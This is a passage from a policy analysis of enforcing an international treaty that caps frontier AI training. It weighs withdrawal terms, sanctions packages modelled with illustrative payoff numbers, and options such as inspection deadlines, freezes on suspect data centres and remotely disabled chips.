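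Finke recommends a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties still couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. T would probably prefer Finke's version, which has a five-year limit. B would worry that a state that wanted to race could refuse every proposed condition until the five years ran out, and that companies would spend the final year preparing.

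### Compensation and access for third states

Allies often suspect that an enforcer will leave them to bear the costs of sanctions, as Europeans did over the Siberian pipeline. The draft requires Council members to pay for the treaty's regular budget, but it has no fund for third states that lose trade because of sanctions. A could offer C a fixed share of the drop in its recorded exports to T. A formula would make it harder for C to exaggerate its losses and for A to reward only its friends.

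Poorer countries need different terms. In a post on states that stay out, MIRI, the institute behind the draft, suggests that richer members share the costs and provide technical help. It also suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. The post pairs these benefits with bans on importing AI services from countries that don't join. A developing country could reasonably see this as a bribe and a threat. Placing the clusters in several countries and guaranteeing each member a share would make it harder for A to withdraw access.

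Sharing access would also be easier early on. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a treaty modelled on the draft and would let people keep running today's models, which it considers not catastrophically dangerous. Once someone had built a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters, either to watch how people used the model or to make sure that chips ran only approved models.

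### Two packages for the same breach

Suppose T does most of the world's advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory chips. T signs the treaty, then trains a model at ten times the cap. C is A's ally and makes memory chips. D, a developing country, makes no chips and rents cheap computing power from T. No government has faced this situation, so the predictions below are inferences. The numbers are invented.

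In the first package, A is still training its own models. It announces the breach based on its own intelligence and will lift the sanctions when T is "no longer a threat". It offers C and D nothing and threatens to restrict their exports if they don't help.

In the second package, A had stopped training before T's breach, and T's inspectors work in A's data centres. The breach has been confirmed by a neutral panel. The sanctions end when T deletes the model and lets inspectors in. C recovers part of its losses from a fund, and D gets time on supervised computing clusters.

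The embargo is the same in both cases. If everyone takes part, T loses 12, including 4 from losing C's memory chips.

As in the earlier example, the model is worth 5 to the target, T. The danger of falling behind counts as a loss of 12 if A keeps training and 3 if A has verifiably stopped. Under the first package, T sees only a 50% chance that A will lift the sanctions. By yielding, T would reduce its expected loss from sanctions by 6 but lose 17 (5 + 12), so it refuses. Under the second package, T puts the chance at 90%. Yielding would reduce its expected loss from sanctions by 10.8, which is more than the 8 (5 + 3) it would lose, so it yields.

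If C drops out, T loses only 8 from the embargo. Under the second package, yielding would then save T 7.2, which is too little to persuade it, so the better package still works only if C takes part.

**The chip-making ally.** T can retaliate by refusing to package C's memory chips. Suppose C would lose 3 from this, on top of 0.5 in lost sales to T. Under the first package, C's embargo might slow T down but wouldn't change T's decision. C would probably join only if A threatened it with a loss of more than 3.5, and leave when the threat weakened.

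Under the second package, C's help decides whether T yields. If C still puts the chance of catastrophe at 6%, stopping T is worth 6 to it, and it joins without compensation. If C puts the chance at 2%, stopping T is worth only 2, so C stays out unless the fund pays it more than 1.5.

**The developing state.** D's help makes little difference to T under either package. Under the first, D loses its cheap computing power and has no say. It would probably announce compliance but not look hard for violations. Under the second, the supervised clusters replace some of that computing power, and D could bring a complaint against A before the same panel. It would probably cooperate more fully, but mainly to keep its access to the clusters, so its cooperation wouldn't show that it feared a catastrophe.

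The second package would still fail if the model itself were worth much more to T. It is also a large sacrifice for A, which has to give up its own training before it knows whether anyone will cheat. An enforcer that mainly wants to win would offer such terms only if it thought it couldn't stop T without them.

### When the breach is faster than the procedure

Independent panels and reply deadlines may give T enough time to finish a prohibited training run. With 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, T could finish a run at ten times the cap in about three days, two days before the draft requires it to answer the first complaint. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 29 days, which might leave time for an inspection. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of that size.

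The speed of a breach also depends on how close to a dangerous model the treaty lets members get. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, argues that progress accelerates because capable models help researchers build their successors. A state that starts 80% of the way to a dangerous model would cover the remaining distance faster than it got from 60% to 80%. A lower cap therefore gives a careful procedure more time to work, but it requires every member, including the honest ones, to give up more.

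States could also agree on some penalties in advance. If T refused to admit inspectors or missed a deadline, chip deliveries could stop without a vote. Like the snapback rule for Iran, this would prevent a friendly power from blocking the penalty. The draft sets deadlines but attaches no automatic penalty to missing them. The trigger would have to be something outsiders can easily observe, such as a locked gate. If it depended on a disputed reading of T's electricity use, states would argue about whether the trigger had been met instead of about the penalty.

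Provisional measures could cover less clear cases. Under the draft, the technical body can already order a pause in a training run it is monitoring, and its director can change some limits for 30 days before the Council has to approve them. A treaty could add a 30-day freeze on a suspect data centre while the panel investigates. If the panel found nothing, the freeze would end and the accuser would pay for the lost time. A freeze is much easier to undo than an air strike, so it needs less proof. An accuser could still abuse it by making one accusation after another, so the treaty would have to limit the number of freezes and forbid a second one on the same evidence.

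It might be hard to impose a freeze on a state that doesn't cooperate. The draft allows for chips that the Council could switch off remotely, which would work very quickly. But C would be unlikely to want the United States and China to be able to switch off its data centres. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission. C might accept these if it were one of those countries.

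Without some quick and reversible measure, a frightened state is likely to act alone. The draft calls for sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council before any Protective Action, except in emergencies. It doesn't specify who decides what counts as an emergency, so in practice the state about to strike would decide.
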